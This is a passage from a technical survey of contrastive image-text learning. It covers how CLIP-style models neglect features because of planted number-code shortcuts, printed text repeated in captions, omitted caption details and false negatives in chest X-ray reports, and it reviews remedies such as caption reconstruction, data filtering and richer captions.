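Decorrelation pushes the model to use the available dimensions, but which features they encode depends on the rest of the objective. In *Pan-FM*, which covers data from several organs, SimCLR and other methods that distinguish between examples consistently did better than Barlow Twins and VICReg. That comparison measured task performance, not whether the models recovered particular features.

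By 2026, image-text methods had begun to replace the covariance penalty with SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all directions. *Non-Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Predictive Embedding Alignment* (2026) used it to train medical image encoders against a frozen text encoder. Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, trained both encoders from scratch without negatives. Each encoder has a small network that predicts the other side's embedding, and the prediction error changes only the encoder making the prediction. The alternative, direct matching, pulls both embeddings towards each other. They compared the versions after 20,000 training steps:

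| Objective | Effective rank, images | ImageNet zero-shot (%) | ImageNet probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Direct matching with SIGReg | 170 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Prediction | 161 | 9.4 | 14.4 |
| Prediction with SIGReg | 477 | 25.2 | 27.5 |

SIGReg raised the rank under direct matching from 3 to 170, but the probe still recognised hardly any classes. Prediction alone gave a slightly lower rank but more than five times the probe accuracy. So in a real network, as in the example with noise, a high rank does not show that the encoder has learned useful features. A very low rank is still a reliable warning, since 3 dimensions can hold little information.

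In longer training on 92 million pairs, the full method nearly matched InfoNCE on the ImageNet probe (65.4% against 65.8%) but had lower zero-shot accuracy (42.5% against 47.3%). It did better than InfoNCE in tests that use the encoder's outputs for separate patches of the image. When a linear classifier used these outputs to label the objects and surfaces in each part of a scene, the overlap with the correct regions on the ADE20K dataset was 23.2%, compared with 20.9% for InfoNCE. The image encoder therefore seems to keep more local detail, even though matching against text is less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues changed the whole objective, not only the decorrelation term, so the improvement may come as much from prediction as from the more even spread.

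## Number codes planted in captioned photographs

A planted shortcut for CLIP has to appear in both the image and its caption. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) overlaid a number unrelated to the scene on each photograph, in handwritten digits, and appended the same number to its captions. If a model trained on these pairs is poor at matching photographs to captions once the numbers are removed, the numbers have probably displaced features that the model would otherwise have used.

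### The codes and the controls

Every code has six digits, padded with zeros where needed. One caption about a baseball player, for example, ends in "1 0 1 9 9 2", and the same digits run across the top of the photograph. The digits in the image come from MNIST, with a new handwritten sample each time, so the image encoder has to recognize each digit in different handwriting. Spaces between the digits in the caption keep the text encoder from treating the code as a single word. Bleeker and colleagues added the codes after randomly altering the images, so cropping could not remove them.

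The experiments used two collections of photographs with five captions per photograph: Flickr30k, which has 31,000 photographs, and MS-COCO, which has about 123,000. CLIP started from OpenAI's weights and trained for another five epochs. VSE++, an older and smaller image-caption model, trained from scratch for 30 epochs. Both models used the InfoNCE loss, although VSE++ normally uses a different one.

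The training sets differed only in their codes:

- no codes at all
- a code in the photographs only, or in the captions only
- a unique code for each photograph, repeated in all five of its captions
- a code of n bits, drawn at random for each pair in a batch from about 2ⁿ numbers, so that with a small n several pairs share a code

The test was retrieval, in which the model ranks all test captions for each photograph and all test photographs for each caption. Recall at k is the percentage of queries for which a correct match appears in the top k. The recall sum adds recall at 1, 5 and 10 in both directions, so its maximum is 600.

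### What the models lost

After training with unique codes, both models scored perfectly when the test pairs also had codes. Without codes in the test, CLIP's recall sum was about 436 on Flickr30k, compared with 543.5 after ordinary fine-tuning, and about 149 on MS-COCO, compared with 447.5. Both scores were lower than CLIP's before any fine-tuning. VSE++ fell from 409 to 3.4 on Flickr30k and from 364 to 0.7 on MS-COCO. Random guessing would score about 3.2 and 0.6, so VSE++ could match nothing except the codes.

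The models trained with codes in only the photographs or only the captions are an important control for any harm the digits could do just by covering part of the photograph or lengthening the caption. CLIP's score did not change in these models, and VSE++ lost a little when the codes were in the captions, mainly on MS-COCO. The large losses therefore occurred only when the code could help to match a pair. Putting the same number on every pair, a code of zero bits, did not harm CLIP either, and the losses grew as the number of bits increased.

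The test cannot distinguish features that the encoders no longer represent from features that they still represent but that no longer affect the match. A model that depends on codes may also produce odd embeddings for a photograph without one. The one-sided control does not rule this out, because those models had learned to ignore the codes. Bleeker and colleagues did not report a test that gave every pair the same code, which would have kept the inputs similar to the training data while making the code useless for matching. They also did not report linear probes, which would have shown what each encoder still represented.

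### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

Saturation is enough to explain the VSE++ result, because the model started with no features and the codes solved the matching task before it had to learn any others. CLIP started with good features, which a vanishing gradient would have left unchanged. CLIP's score fell below its original level, which means that fine-tuning actively weakened the role of those features in matching images to captions.

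Scaling the embeddings to length one offers a possible reason. Suppose that a share s of each embedding's squared length encodes the code and the remaining 1 − s encodes the scene, and that different codes are at right angles to each other. Let g be the gap in similarity between a true pair and its closest mismatch if the embeddings encode only the scene. The gap for the full embeddings is then

$$s+(1-s)\,g$$

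With g = 0.3, the gap is 0.3 without the code, 0.65 if the code takes up half of the squared length, and 1 if the code takes up all of it. Whenever g is below 1, moving weight from the scene to the code widens the gap and lowers the loss. The gradient shrinks as the model learns to match the pairs in every batch by their codes, which may be why some of CLIP's earlier ability survived.

CLIP kept about 80% of its recall sum on Flickr30k but only a third on MS-COCO. MS-COCO has four times as many photographs, so five epochs include about four times as many updates that can weaken the old features. Its test set also has more candidates, so the same damage lowers recall more.

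### Does training with several captions always lose information?

Bleeker and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason to expect losses, based on the fact that captions of one photograph differ. Take a photograph of some boats and a car. One caption mentions that the car is red, and another that it is on a street. Let S be the information that the photograph shares with both captions (the boats and the car), $C_A$ what it shares only with caption A (red) and $C_B$ what it shares only with caption B (the street). The information relevant to the matching task is

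$$R=C_A+C_B+S$$

An image embedding is *sufficient* for a caption if it keeps everything the photograph reveals about that caption. It is *minimally sufficient* if it also keeps as little else as possible, and *task-optimal* if it is sufficient for all the photograph's captions. According to Theorem 1, InfoNCE training with several captions produces minimally sufficient image embeddings, which are never task-optimal.

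The proof compares the information in two embeddings. One that is minimally sufficient for caption A contains $C_A+S$, while a task-optimal one contains $C_A+C_B+S$, which is more whenever caption B adds something. The inequality is correct, but the proof assumes that training produces an embedding that is minimal for a single caption. In Bleeker and colleagues' set-up, each photograph appears five times per epoch, once with each caption. The image encoder does not take the caption as input, so it has to produce an embedding that works for all five.

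A small example shows how this affects the loss. Suppose the car is red or blue and stands on a street or in a harbour, with all four combinations equally common. Each caption mentions either the colour or the place, chosen at random. The four possible captions are equally common, which gives two bits of uncertainty. Seeing the photograph leaves two equally likely captions, or one bit of uncertainty, so the photograph and caption share one bit of information. An embedding that encodes only the colour leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty, because the caption for a red car is "red" half the time and "street" or "harbour" a quarter of the time each. It therefore shares only half a bit with the caption.

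With very many negatives, the lowest loss an image encoder can reach is log N minus the information its embedding shares with a randomly chosen caption. Encoding both colour and place therefore lowers the loss by another half bit. More generally, an encoder at the minimum must preserve the probability of every possible caption given the photograph. Since the order of the five captions is arbitrary, its embedding is sufficient for each of them, which makes it task-optimal by Bleeker and colleagues' definition. The "never" in Theorem 1 therefore does not hold for an encoder that is trained on all the captions.

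A weaker version of the claim is true. An image embedding cannot point in exactly the same direction as five different caption embeddings, so it has to be a compromise. If two captions have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best image embedding is about (0.71, 0.71), which has a similarity of 0.71 to both and contains something from each. The argument about the minimum also assumes flexible encoders and many negatives. In a real batch, the loss can be close to zero long before the encoder has learned every detail.

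The experiments do not support the theorem either. A unique code is the same in all five captions, so it belongs to S, as do the boats and the car. A minimally sufficient embedding would keep all of these. Without the code, VSE++ matched images and captions no better than chance, so its embeddings were not even minimally sufficient, and Bleeker and colleagues point out that much of S was still available to learn. Saturation explains this result better than differences between captions do. Bleeker and colleagues suggest giving every caption its own code to test whether training loses information specific to one caption.

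### Two remedies

Bleeker and colleagues tried two ways to keep information about the scene in the embeddings. Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke had already introduced the first, latent target decoding, in *Reducing Predictive Feature Suppression in Resource-Constrained Contrastive Image-Caption Retrieval* (2022). It requires the caption's embedding to contain enough information to reconstruct the caption's meaning. They thought reconstructing the photograph's pixels would fill the embedding with local detail that no caption mentions. If the caption is reconstructed word by word, a good decoder can predict many words from the preceding ones and make little use of the embedding.

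Their decoder instead predicts a single vector, the embedding of the same caption from Sentence-BERT, a separate model trained to represent the meaning of sentences. The reconstruction loss $L_{rec}$ is one minus the cosine similarity between the prediction and that vector. One version of the method simply adds this loss to InfoNCE. The other treats it as a constraint, with an upper bound η on the reconstruction loss:

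$$\max_\lambda\ \min\ L_{\text{InfoNCE}}+\lambda\Big(\frac{L_{rec}}{\eta}-1\Big)$$

The minimum is taken over the weights of the encoders and the decoder. The multiplier λ grows while the reconstruction loss is above the bound and shrinks once it is below, so reconstruction affects training only as much as the bound requires. Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke found that the constraint improved retrieval but the simple sum did not. But for CLIP with planted codes, the simple sum worked best.

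The decoder acts only on the text encoder. The image encoder benefits indirectly, because it must include the caption embedding's information about the scene to match that embedding closely.

The other remedy, implicit feature modification, requires every true pair to score higher than its mismatches by a wider margin. The table lists recall sums for models trained with unique codes and tested without them.

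| Model and data | InfoNCE alone | With latent target decoding | With implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

The figures are averages over three runs. Implicit feature modification had its own baseline runs, which differed from those in the first column by at most ten points. On Flickr30k, it recovered a little over half of what CLIP had lost, while latent target decoding recovered about a quarter. CLIP's baseline there had a standard deviation of about 12 points across runs, so latent target decoding's 27-point gain is less certain than it appears in the table. On MS-COCO, both methods recovered about a quarter of the loss.

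Only latent target decoding helped VSE++. Its reconstruction loss does not depend on the negatives, so it still provides a gradient once the codes are enough to match images with captions. With implicit feature modification, a model trained from scratch can achieve the wider margin by separating the codes further, much as SimCLR did with the handwriting in CIFAR-MNIST. The method probably worked for CLIP because CLIP already had features of the scene that could contribute to the margin.

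Without planted codes, latent target decoding did not change CLIP's scores but raised those of VSE++ by 7 to 11 points. Implicit feature modification raised CLIP's scores by 1 to 3 points and lowered those of VSE++ by 4 to 9. The pretrained CLIP may already have had the features that reconstruction would add, or retrieval on these datasets may not need them.

### Reconstructing captions in 2025 and 2026

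Later researchers used reconstruction to counter a form of neglect that occurs with ordinary data. CLIP often fails to distinguish a horse eating grass from grass eating a horse. Captions express such relations, but a random batch seldom contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so the model can usually match images to captions without learning the relations. None of the following experiments planted codes, and it is unknown whether the newer methods would work against them.

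Kwon, Min and Sohn (2025), in *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions*, returned to reconstructing words, with two changes that address the objection Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke had raised. The decoder comes from T5, a pretrained language model, and stays frozen, so it cannot adapt to the style of the captions. The decoder also has to produce a different caption of the same photograph. When it had to produce the original caption, the text encoder became too sensitive to exact wording, and the embeddings of paraphrases drifted apart during training. A second loss pulls these embeddings together.

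However, using another caption as the reconstruction target mainly rewards information that the captions share, and does little to reward details that only one of them mentions. For example, knowing that the car is red does not help to predict a caption that places it on a street.

The new losses improved accuracy only slightly. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 MS-COCO examples, using captions altered by simple rules as hard negatives. Average accuracy on five benchmarks of how well a model understands relations between words and images was 62.2% without the new losses, 63.9% with reconstruction and 64.1% with both losses. Without hard negatives, adding both losses to ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 57.0% to 58.2%. The hard negatives thus added about five points, and the new losses one or two. Each result comes from a single run. Giving reconstruction too much weight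 lowered accuracy to 61.8%.

The final model was also worse at ordinary classification, with an average zero-shot accuracy of 48.8% on 23 datasets, compared with 55.8% for the original CLIP. Reconstruction may not be the cause, since other models fine-tuned for the same purpose without it scored between 48.2% and 54.6%.

In *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, Li, Huang and Tian (2026) hide the words for relations and attributes in a caption and train a small network to fill them in from the photograph and the remaining words. They also hide the corresponding parts of the photograph and reconstruct the pixels with the help of the caption. Both reconstruction losses mainly update the text encoder, because earlier work had identified it as weaker than the image encoder. Further contrastive losses keep the embeddings of incomplete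 captions and photographs close to those of the complete ones.

Average accuracy on five similar sets of tests rose from 61.2% to 67.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised it only to 61.8%. Zero-shot classification accuracy fell from 59.5% to 58.0%, almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning (57.9%), so the new losses did not lower it further. The learning rate for CLIP was a twentieth of Kwon and colleagues', which may partly explain why the model forgot less.

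Accuracy rose most in recognising the correct word order of a caption, from 54.1% to 76.0%. But when Li and colleagues probed the text embeddings for whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, accuracy rose only from 64.8% to 65.7%. The two tests are not equivalent, but the contrast suggests that the text encoder already represented much of the word order and that the training mainly taught the model to use it when matching images and captions.

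During pretraining, *GoldiCLIP* (2026) also trains a decoder to write captions and answer questions about an image from the image encoder's features. The text passes through CLIP's text encoder before it reaches the decoder, so both encoders learn from the decoder's errors as well as from matching images with text.

### Reconstructing images

Other researchers wanted the local detail, so they reconstructed the image despite the objection from Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke. *UniLiP* (2025) first trained a decoder on CLIP's frozen features, but the decoder produced only blurry pictures, which illustrates how much local detail CLIP lacks. *UniLiP* then trained CLIP itself to improve the pictures, while penalizing it for moving too far from its original features.

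Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation*, used a frozen diffusion model, which restores a noisy image by predicting the noise. The model receives CLIP's embedding of the image as a guide, so a more detailed embedding should allow a better prediction. When they added a contrastive loss on the image embeddings to this reconstruction loss, the gradients of the two losses conflicted in 86.3% of training steps. The contrastive loss came to dominate, and reconstruction stopped improving.

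Their solution applies the contrastive loss to the predicted noise. The prediction guided by an image's own embedding should resemble both the true noise and the prediction guided by an altered view of the same image. It should differ from predictions guided by other images. On a test of visual details that CLIP tends to confuse, accuracy was 19.2% for the original CLIP, 23.0% with the simple sum and 33.3% with the combined loss.

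Reconstruction can also make a model neglect features that it used to represent well. GenHancer, an earlier method without a contrastive loss, reached 31.8% on the same test. But when Han and colleagues grouped ImageNet photographs by the similarity of their GenHancer embeddings, the groups matched the true classes for 26% of the photographs, compared with 53% for the original CLIP and 66% for their own method. The recovery of details was still uneven. Accuracy rose from 53% to 73% for colour and from 13% to 47% for viewpoint, but did not change for orientation and fell from 13% to 7% for the relative position of objects. That drop is a single test item, because there were only about 15 items for each kind of detail.

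## What web captions repeat and what they leave out

Web data contains a natural version of the planted number codes. Book covers, posters and product photographs carry printed words that their captions often repeat, so CLIP can match the pair by reading and neglect other features that would also help. Captions also leave most of an image undescribed. This causes a different kind of neglect, because a detail that no caption mentions can't help with the match at all.

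### Words that appear in both image and caption

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-recognition model on the roughly two billion images of LAION-2B. It found text in 55% of them. In 33% of all images, at least one printed word also appeared in the caption. Across the dataset, 15% of caption words appeared in the image, or 30% when counting near-matches to allow for misread letters.

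Such a count can't show whether the picture also matches the caption. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 pairs from LAION by hand:

| What in the image corresponds to the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The picture, with no text in the image | 46.7% |
| The picture, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8% |
| Both the picture and the text | 19.1% |
| Only the text | 20.7% |
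| Nothing | 3.7% |

Reading therefore helps with about 40% of the pairs, and for half of those it is the only way to make the match.

Part of the reason is that LAION's creators kept only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP rated as similar enough, and printed text raises that rating. When Lin and colleagues painted over the words that a caption repeated, the average similarity between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.299. Painting over randomly chosen areas of a similar kind lowered it only to 0.334. In Conceptual 12M, a web dataset whose creators did not filter with CLIP, 37% of the images contain text and only 6% of caption words appear in the image. The two datasets differ in other ways too, but filtering with a model that can recognize printed text seems likely to select data that trains the next model to recognize it.

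### Training with and without printed text

Lin and colleagues then trained CLIP models with the same settings on subsets of LAION-2B of equal size. With 12 million pairs and a ResNet-50 image encoder, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 36.0% for the model trained on a random subset, 40.9% for the one that saw only images without text, and 12.9% for the one that saw only images with text.

The harm depended on how much of the printed text the captions repeated. In a second comparison, every image contained text, and each subset had 3 million pairs. Accuracy was 19.3% when no caption word matched the printed text, close to the 20.4% of a random subset. It dropped to 3.1% when at least 30% of the caption's words matched, and to 1.2% when all of them did. Likewise, the planted number codes did no harm when they appeared only in the photograph.

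The loss of accuracy looks like explaining away, but it may have another cause. A caption that consists of the title on a book cover describes nothing else in the image. Selecting such captions for training adds a shortcut but also removes descriptions, and the model may have lost accuracy because it had little else to learn from. Separating the two causes requires captions that describe the picture and are also printed on it.

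Maini and colleagues made such pairs. They started with 180,000 photographs of ImageNet objects and their web captions, then added more pairs of one type at a time. The number of training steps stayed the same. The table gives the change in zero-shot accuracy on ten ImageNet classes per million added pairs, which they call the utility of that type:

| Added pairs | Utility |
|---|---|
| Photograph and its caption | +0.23 |
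| The same, with an unrelated caption printed on the photograph | +0.24 |
| The same, with its own caption printed on the photograph | +0.27 |
| Unrelated picture with the caption printed on it | −0.89 |
| Unrelated picture without text | −0.80 |

Printing the caption on the photograph did not make the pair any less useful, although the model could have matched the two by reading alone. This may be because the original 180,000 photographs had no captions printed on them, so the encoder still had to learn to recognise objects. In the experiments with number codes, every pair had a code, and the model could match pairs using the code alone. Web data lies between these extremes. However, the test covers only ten object classes, so printed captions might still have kept the encoder from learning finer details.

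Pairs whose captions match only the text in the image were about as harmful as pairs that don't match at all. With a fixed number of training steps, each pair that teaches the model nothing about objects takes the place of one that would have, so these pairs can do harm even without suppressing visual features.

### Filtering out pairs that only match by text

The *T-MARS* method covers the text in each image with the colour of the surrounding pixels and uses an existing CLIP model to compare the masked image with its caption. It then discards the least similar half of the pairs. Training uses the original, unmasked images of the remaining pairs. Of the 500 pairs that Maini and colleagues had sorted, the method discarded 95 of the 103 that matched only through text. It kept 46 of the 96 that matched through both picture and text, while a filter that removes every image whose text matches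 its caption kept 21.

They compared filters on data from LAION-400M and from DataComp, a benchmark for methods of selecting web data. Within each column, all models trained on the same number of examples, counting repeats, so a model with a smaller filtered set repeated each example more often.

| Filter | ImageNet accuracy, 64 million LAION pairs | ImageNet accuracy, 128 million DataComp pairs |
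|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 17.6% |
| High CLIP similarity | 25.7% | 27.3% |
| No text that matches the caption | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| *T-MARS* | 32.5% | 33.0% |

Some of the gain may be unrelated to printed text, because the method also discards ordinary photographs whose captions fit poorly. But on LAION, selecting by CLIP similarity without covering the text lowered accuracy slightly, so covering it clearly matters.

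Models trained on images without printed text become worse at reading. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a related image-text model, on subsets of 3 million pairs and tested how often it found the right image for a caption. On MS-COCO photographs, which test scene recognition, it succeeded 48.9% of the time after training on a random subset. Training only on images without text raised this slightly to 50.0%, and training only on images with text lowered it to 42.9%. On TextCaps, whose captions refer to writing in the image, the random subset gave 56.3%, images without text gave 31.8%, and images with text gave 70.1%.

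### Written words as misleading labels

A model that relies on reading can mislabel an object when the writing near it is misleading. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, took 1,162 photographs of objects next to handwritten notes with unrelated words, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. Across 99 CLIP-style models, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than on the same photographs with the writing covered. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, it fell from 99.1% to 40.1%.

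The training data affected how easily the notes misled a model. Westerhoff and colleagues compared OpenCLIP models that had the same ViT-B/16 image encoder but different training data. With the notes visible, a model trained on an unfiltered web collection was right 88.7% of the time, while one trained on the part of that collection with high CLIP similarity was right 71.2% of the time. This fits the idea that CLIP filtering favours printed text, but the first model may also have been worse at reading because it was weaker in general.

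### Object bias

Most of what an image shows is not described in its caption or in any text printed on the image. Captions tend to name the main object and perhaps one or two of its properties. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) studied whether this tendency makes models favour objects over attributes such as colour.

Their measure compares how much each kind of feature affects the similarity of two images. For one object, say a dog, take the average similarity between images that show a dog and subtract the average similarity between images with and without one. Let $D_{obj}$ be the mean of this difference over all objects, and $D_{att}$ the corresponding mean over attributes. The object bias is

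$$\mathrm{MOAD}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_{obj}-D_{att})$$

If sharing an object raises similarity by 0.20 and sharing an attribute raises it by 0.05, the bias is 0.075. An encoder with a positive bias may still represent attributes such as colour accurately, but in a small part of the embedding that has little effect on similarity.

Most of the 98 models that Schrodi and colleagues tested were biased toward objects over attributes, and the bias tended to be smaller in models trained on more data. The size of the bias did not predict how well a model recognised attributes. Models that were good at recognising objects were usually good at recognising attributes too.

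According to Schrodi and colleagues, the bias toward objects depends on how likely a caption is to mention a feature *when the image has it*. Word frequency does not explain the bias, since attribute words occur more often than object words in LAION-2B. "Red" can be a very common word even if most captions of images with something red in them don't mention the colour.

### Changing what the captions mention

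To test this, they made images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, line thickness, swelling and fractures, and changed only the captions. In one experiment, every caption mentioned one chosen feature and one other picked at random. Each model became biased towards the feature its captions always mentioned.

Another experiment separated how often captions mention an attribute from how often each word occurs. Every caption named the digit, but mentioned the attributes just often enough for each word to occur in a tenth of the captions. With seven colours and two sizes, 70% of captions mentioned the colour and 20% the size. The bias towards digits was 0.41 in the smallest model. When every caption mentioned the digit and all the attributes, "large" and "small" each occurred in half of the captions, five times as often as any digit, and the bias fell to 0.14.

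When captions are complete, omission can't cause the bias that remains, but competition between features might. Complete captions distinguish 1,680 combinations, or 10.7 bits, while picking the right caption from a training batch of 128 pairs takes only about 7 bits. Suppose a model has learned every feature except size. On average, only 0.15 negatives per batch then match the true partner on every feature the model knows, so learning size lowers the loss by only about 0.05. If the model had learned size first, the loss would have dropped by 0.69. Explaining away is this reduction in the benefit of learning size once the model knows the other features. If no caption mentioned size, learning it would not lower the loss in either case.

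### Why omission is not explaining away

Explaining away applies only to features that could have helped match images with captions. If captions never mention a feature or anything related to it, the feature could not have helped, so training never rewarded the encoder for representing it.

A larger batch, harder negatives or a loss that doesn't saturate can help a model learn a suppressed feature, but learning one that the captions omit requires different captions or an additional training task that uses the images themselves.

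Captions mention many features only rarely. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched LAION-2B for keywords and checked samples by hand. They estimated that 0.1% of captions describe a spatial relation such as "left of" or "under", 0.1% say what is absent, 0.2% place an event before or after another, and 1.7% give a count between two and ten. By comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2%. Kamath and colleagues attribute the low rates to the ordinary rules of conversation, under which people don't write "there are no parrots" beneath a photograph of a dog and a cat unless someone has asked about parrots.

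CLIP-style models do badly on most of these features. OpenCLIP models of five sizes picked the correct spatial relation from four options 26% to 31% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 combinations of model size, dataset and training length, with datasets from 80 million to 2 billion pairs, and found no improvement with scale on spatial relations or temporal relations (before and after). Counting improved, but slowly. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help, which suggests that speakers of those languages leave much the same things out of their captions.

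Even here, omission may not be the only cause. Kamath and colleagues point out that captions mentioning spatial relations usually also mention the most noticeable things in the image, which are enough to pick it out. So even the rare captions that could teach spatial relations are subject to explaining away. Low accuracy alone can't show how much each cause contributes.

### Which features a model can recover

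Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, distinguish two faults in captions. *Selection bias* leaves features out. *Perturbation bias* gets them wrong, as when a caption calls a black cat red. Their main theorem concerns encoders f for images and g for text that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-g(t)\|-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(f(x))+H(g(t))\big)$$

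where x is an image, t its caption and H the entropy, which is larger the more evenly the embeddings are spread. The best encoders depend only on features that the captions state and never distort.

The first term is zero only if the image and its caption always have the same embedding. If the image embedding varied with a feature that the caption omits, it would change while the caption embedding stayed the same. A distorted feature causes the reverse problem, since the caption changes and the image does not. The entropy terms require the embeddings to fill the whole space, so the encoders must use all the reliable features. Nearby values of these features get different embeddings, but the theorem allows distant values to share one.

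The theorem also assumes continuous features and exactly as many embedding dimensions as there are reliable features. Its objective is a stand-in for InfoNCE and can have different minima. Under these assumptions, even a tiny chance of distortion excludes a feature completely, which is too strict as a description of CLIP. In the linear model, wrong captions only weaken a feature, and a model can still learn it from the correct ones. The theorem also treats each feature as either always or never mentioned, so it doesn't cover features that captions mention only sometimes.

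Experiments by Cai and colleagues support the claim about omission. They trained encoders on photographs of objects that varied independently in seven ways, with captions that mentioned one to five of these features. Probes predicted the mentioned features well and the omitted ones poorly. Some probes were nonlinear, so the encoders probably failed to represent the omitted features, rather than representing them without using them to match images and captions. The experiments provide less evidence about occasional mistakes, because the distorted captions gave the feature a new random value 90% of the time.

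The image embedding can still contain some information about a feature that captions omit if that feature is related to something they mention. In another set of images, whose features depended on each other, training with captions that gave an object's position made its colour partly predictable from the image embedding. Leaving suitable features out of the training captions also improved test performance in a simulation where two of the ten features had a different distribution in the test data.

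### The gap between images and captions

Schrodi and colleagues also link omission to the modality gap, in which CLIP's image and caption embeddings lie in separate regions of the shared space. An image doesn't determine which details its caption will mention, so the image encoder can't place it exactly where the caption lies. Once matching pairs are as close as they can get, the loss can fall further only by separating mismatched pairs. Schrodi and colleagues argue that this pushes the two groups of embeddings apart, because the loss compares images only with captions, never images with images or captions with captions.

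One experiment tested the idea on pairs of identical images, using two encoders that started with the same weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap after training was 0.006. It rose to 0.149 when the second image was cropped in half of the pairs, leaving it with less information than the first. In another test, a CLIP model trained on full captions was trained further with only a quarter of each caption. The gap grew more when the temperature was kept fixed. A model can normally raise its temperature to make its matches less certain, and widening the gap seems to be another way to do so.

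Other researchers dispute the cause of the modality gap. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) analyses two images that share one caption and finds that the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide, which leaves no gap. But this example has no other captions for the model to distinguish, so it is weak evidence about an ordinary batch. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including random initialisation, the loss and insufficient training. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), a mechanistic explanation is still missing.

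Whatever its cause, the gap is poor evidence that a model neglects a feature. Suppose we add the same vector c to every caption embedding:

$$x\cdot(y_j+c)=x\cdot y_j+x\cdot c$$

The extra term is the same for every caption, so it does not change how the captions rank for image x. Schrodi and colleagues confirmed this with a shift that nearly closed the gap in OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The average similarity between corresponding directions for words and images rose from 0.39 to 0.86, while accuracy in recognising attributes stayed at 19.7%.

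### Richer captions

One remedy for captions that leave features out is to add those features. Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on the same 9.3 million images from Conceptual 12M for 30 epochs, one with whole captions, one with halves and one with quarters. The model with whole captions was best at finding the right caption for an image. *CLIP with Quality Captions* (2024) compares models trained for a similar time on 12 million pairs each. The image encoders were better at locating and outlining objects when another model had added visual details to the captions than when a language model had only rephrased them. A language model that sees only the caption can't reliably add details that the caption's writer left out.

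Longer captions do not necessarily mention the missing features. Kamath and colleagues asked people to describe 50 photographs in at least 50 words each. Ten of the captions described a spatial relation and 25 gave a count, about twice the rate in shorter captions. None said that something was absent or described an order of events. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, 52 of 100 captions said what was absent and 44 described an order of events, compared with two each under the original MS-COCO instructions.

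They also tested the effect on training. LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, had a counting accuracy of 49.8%. Fine-tuning on 26,000 ordinary examples raised this to 50.7%, while fine-tuning on the same number of examples, 39% of which involved counting, raised it to 54.4%. LLaVA is trained to produce text, so this doesn't show that training with CLIP's matching loss would benefit as much from the same information.

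### Long captions bring the competition back

A detailed caption gives a model more to learn, but the model has more ways to match the caption to its image using only some of the details. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024) introduced a billion-image dataset with longer, machine-written captions. *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP's performance tends to fall as the share of these captions in the training data grows. *β-CLIP* (2025) cites a finding that training on long captions improves retrieval with long texts but worsens it with short ones.

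Sentence order also matters. Many machine-written captions open with a summary of the whole image. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) says this sentence can act as a shortcut because it is often enough to match the caption to its image. With Long-CLIP, the average similarity to the image was 0.320 for the summary alone and 0.308 for the full caption. The difference is small and could partly arise because a long text is harder to represent in one vector, but the added details did not increase the average similarity.

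The proposed remedy is to train on each caption twice, once in full and once without its first sentence. With that summary removed, the model has to match the image using the remaining details. *CLIPS* (2024) uses a randomly chosen part of each machine-written caption for the matching task, which has a similar effect. Because any part may be chosen, the image encoder benefits from representing details that a complete caption would have made unnecessary.

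*SuperCLIP* changes the training task instead. It keeps the matching loss for short captions and adds a classification loss that trains the image encoder to predict the words in long ones. Each word contributes to this loss even if the others already identify the image. This restores some of the word prediction that CLIP's developers abandoned in favour of matching.

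## Chest X-ray models that get worse as their loss falls

A text can also mislead a model if it is true of too many images. CLIP's loss treats every unpaired text in the batch as wrong, but "No lung opacity" is true of about two thirds of the other chest X-rays in a typical batch. Researchers call an unpaired text that fits the image a false negative. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (Gao, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that false negatives make CLIP-style models first learn clinical findings and then lose them as they come to rely on marks and wording that identify individual pairs.

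### Two failures on MIMIC-CXR

Gao and colleagues trained on 60,000 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. The text for each image was the full report, the impression (the radiologist's short conclusion) or one random sentence from the report. They tested zero-shot recognition of 14 labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random image with the label higher than a random image without it, which is 50% for guessing.

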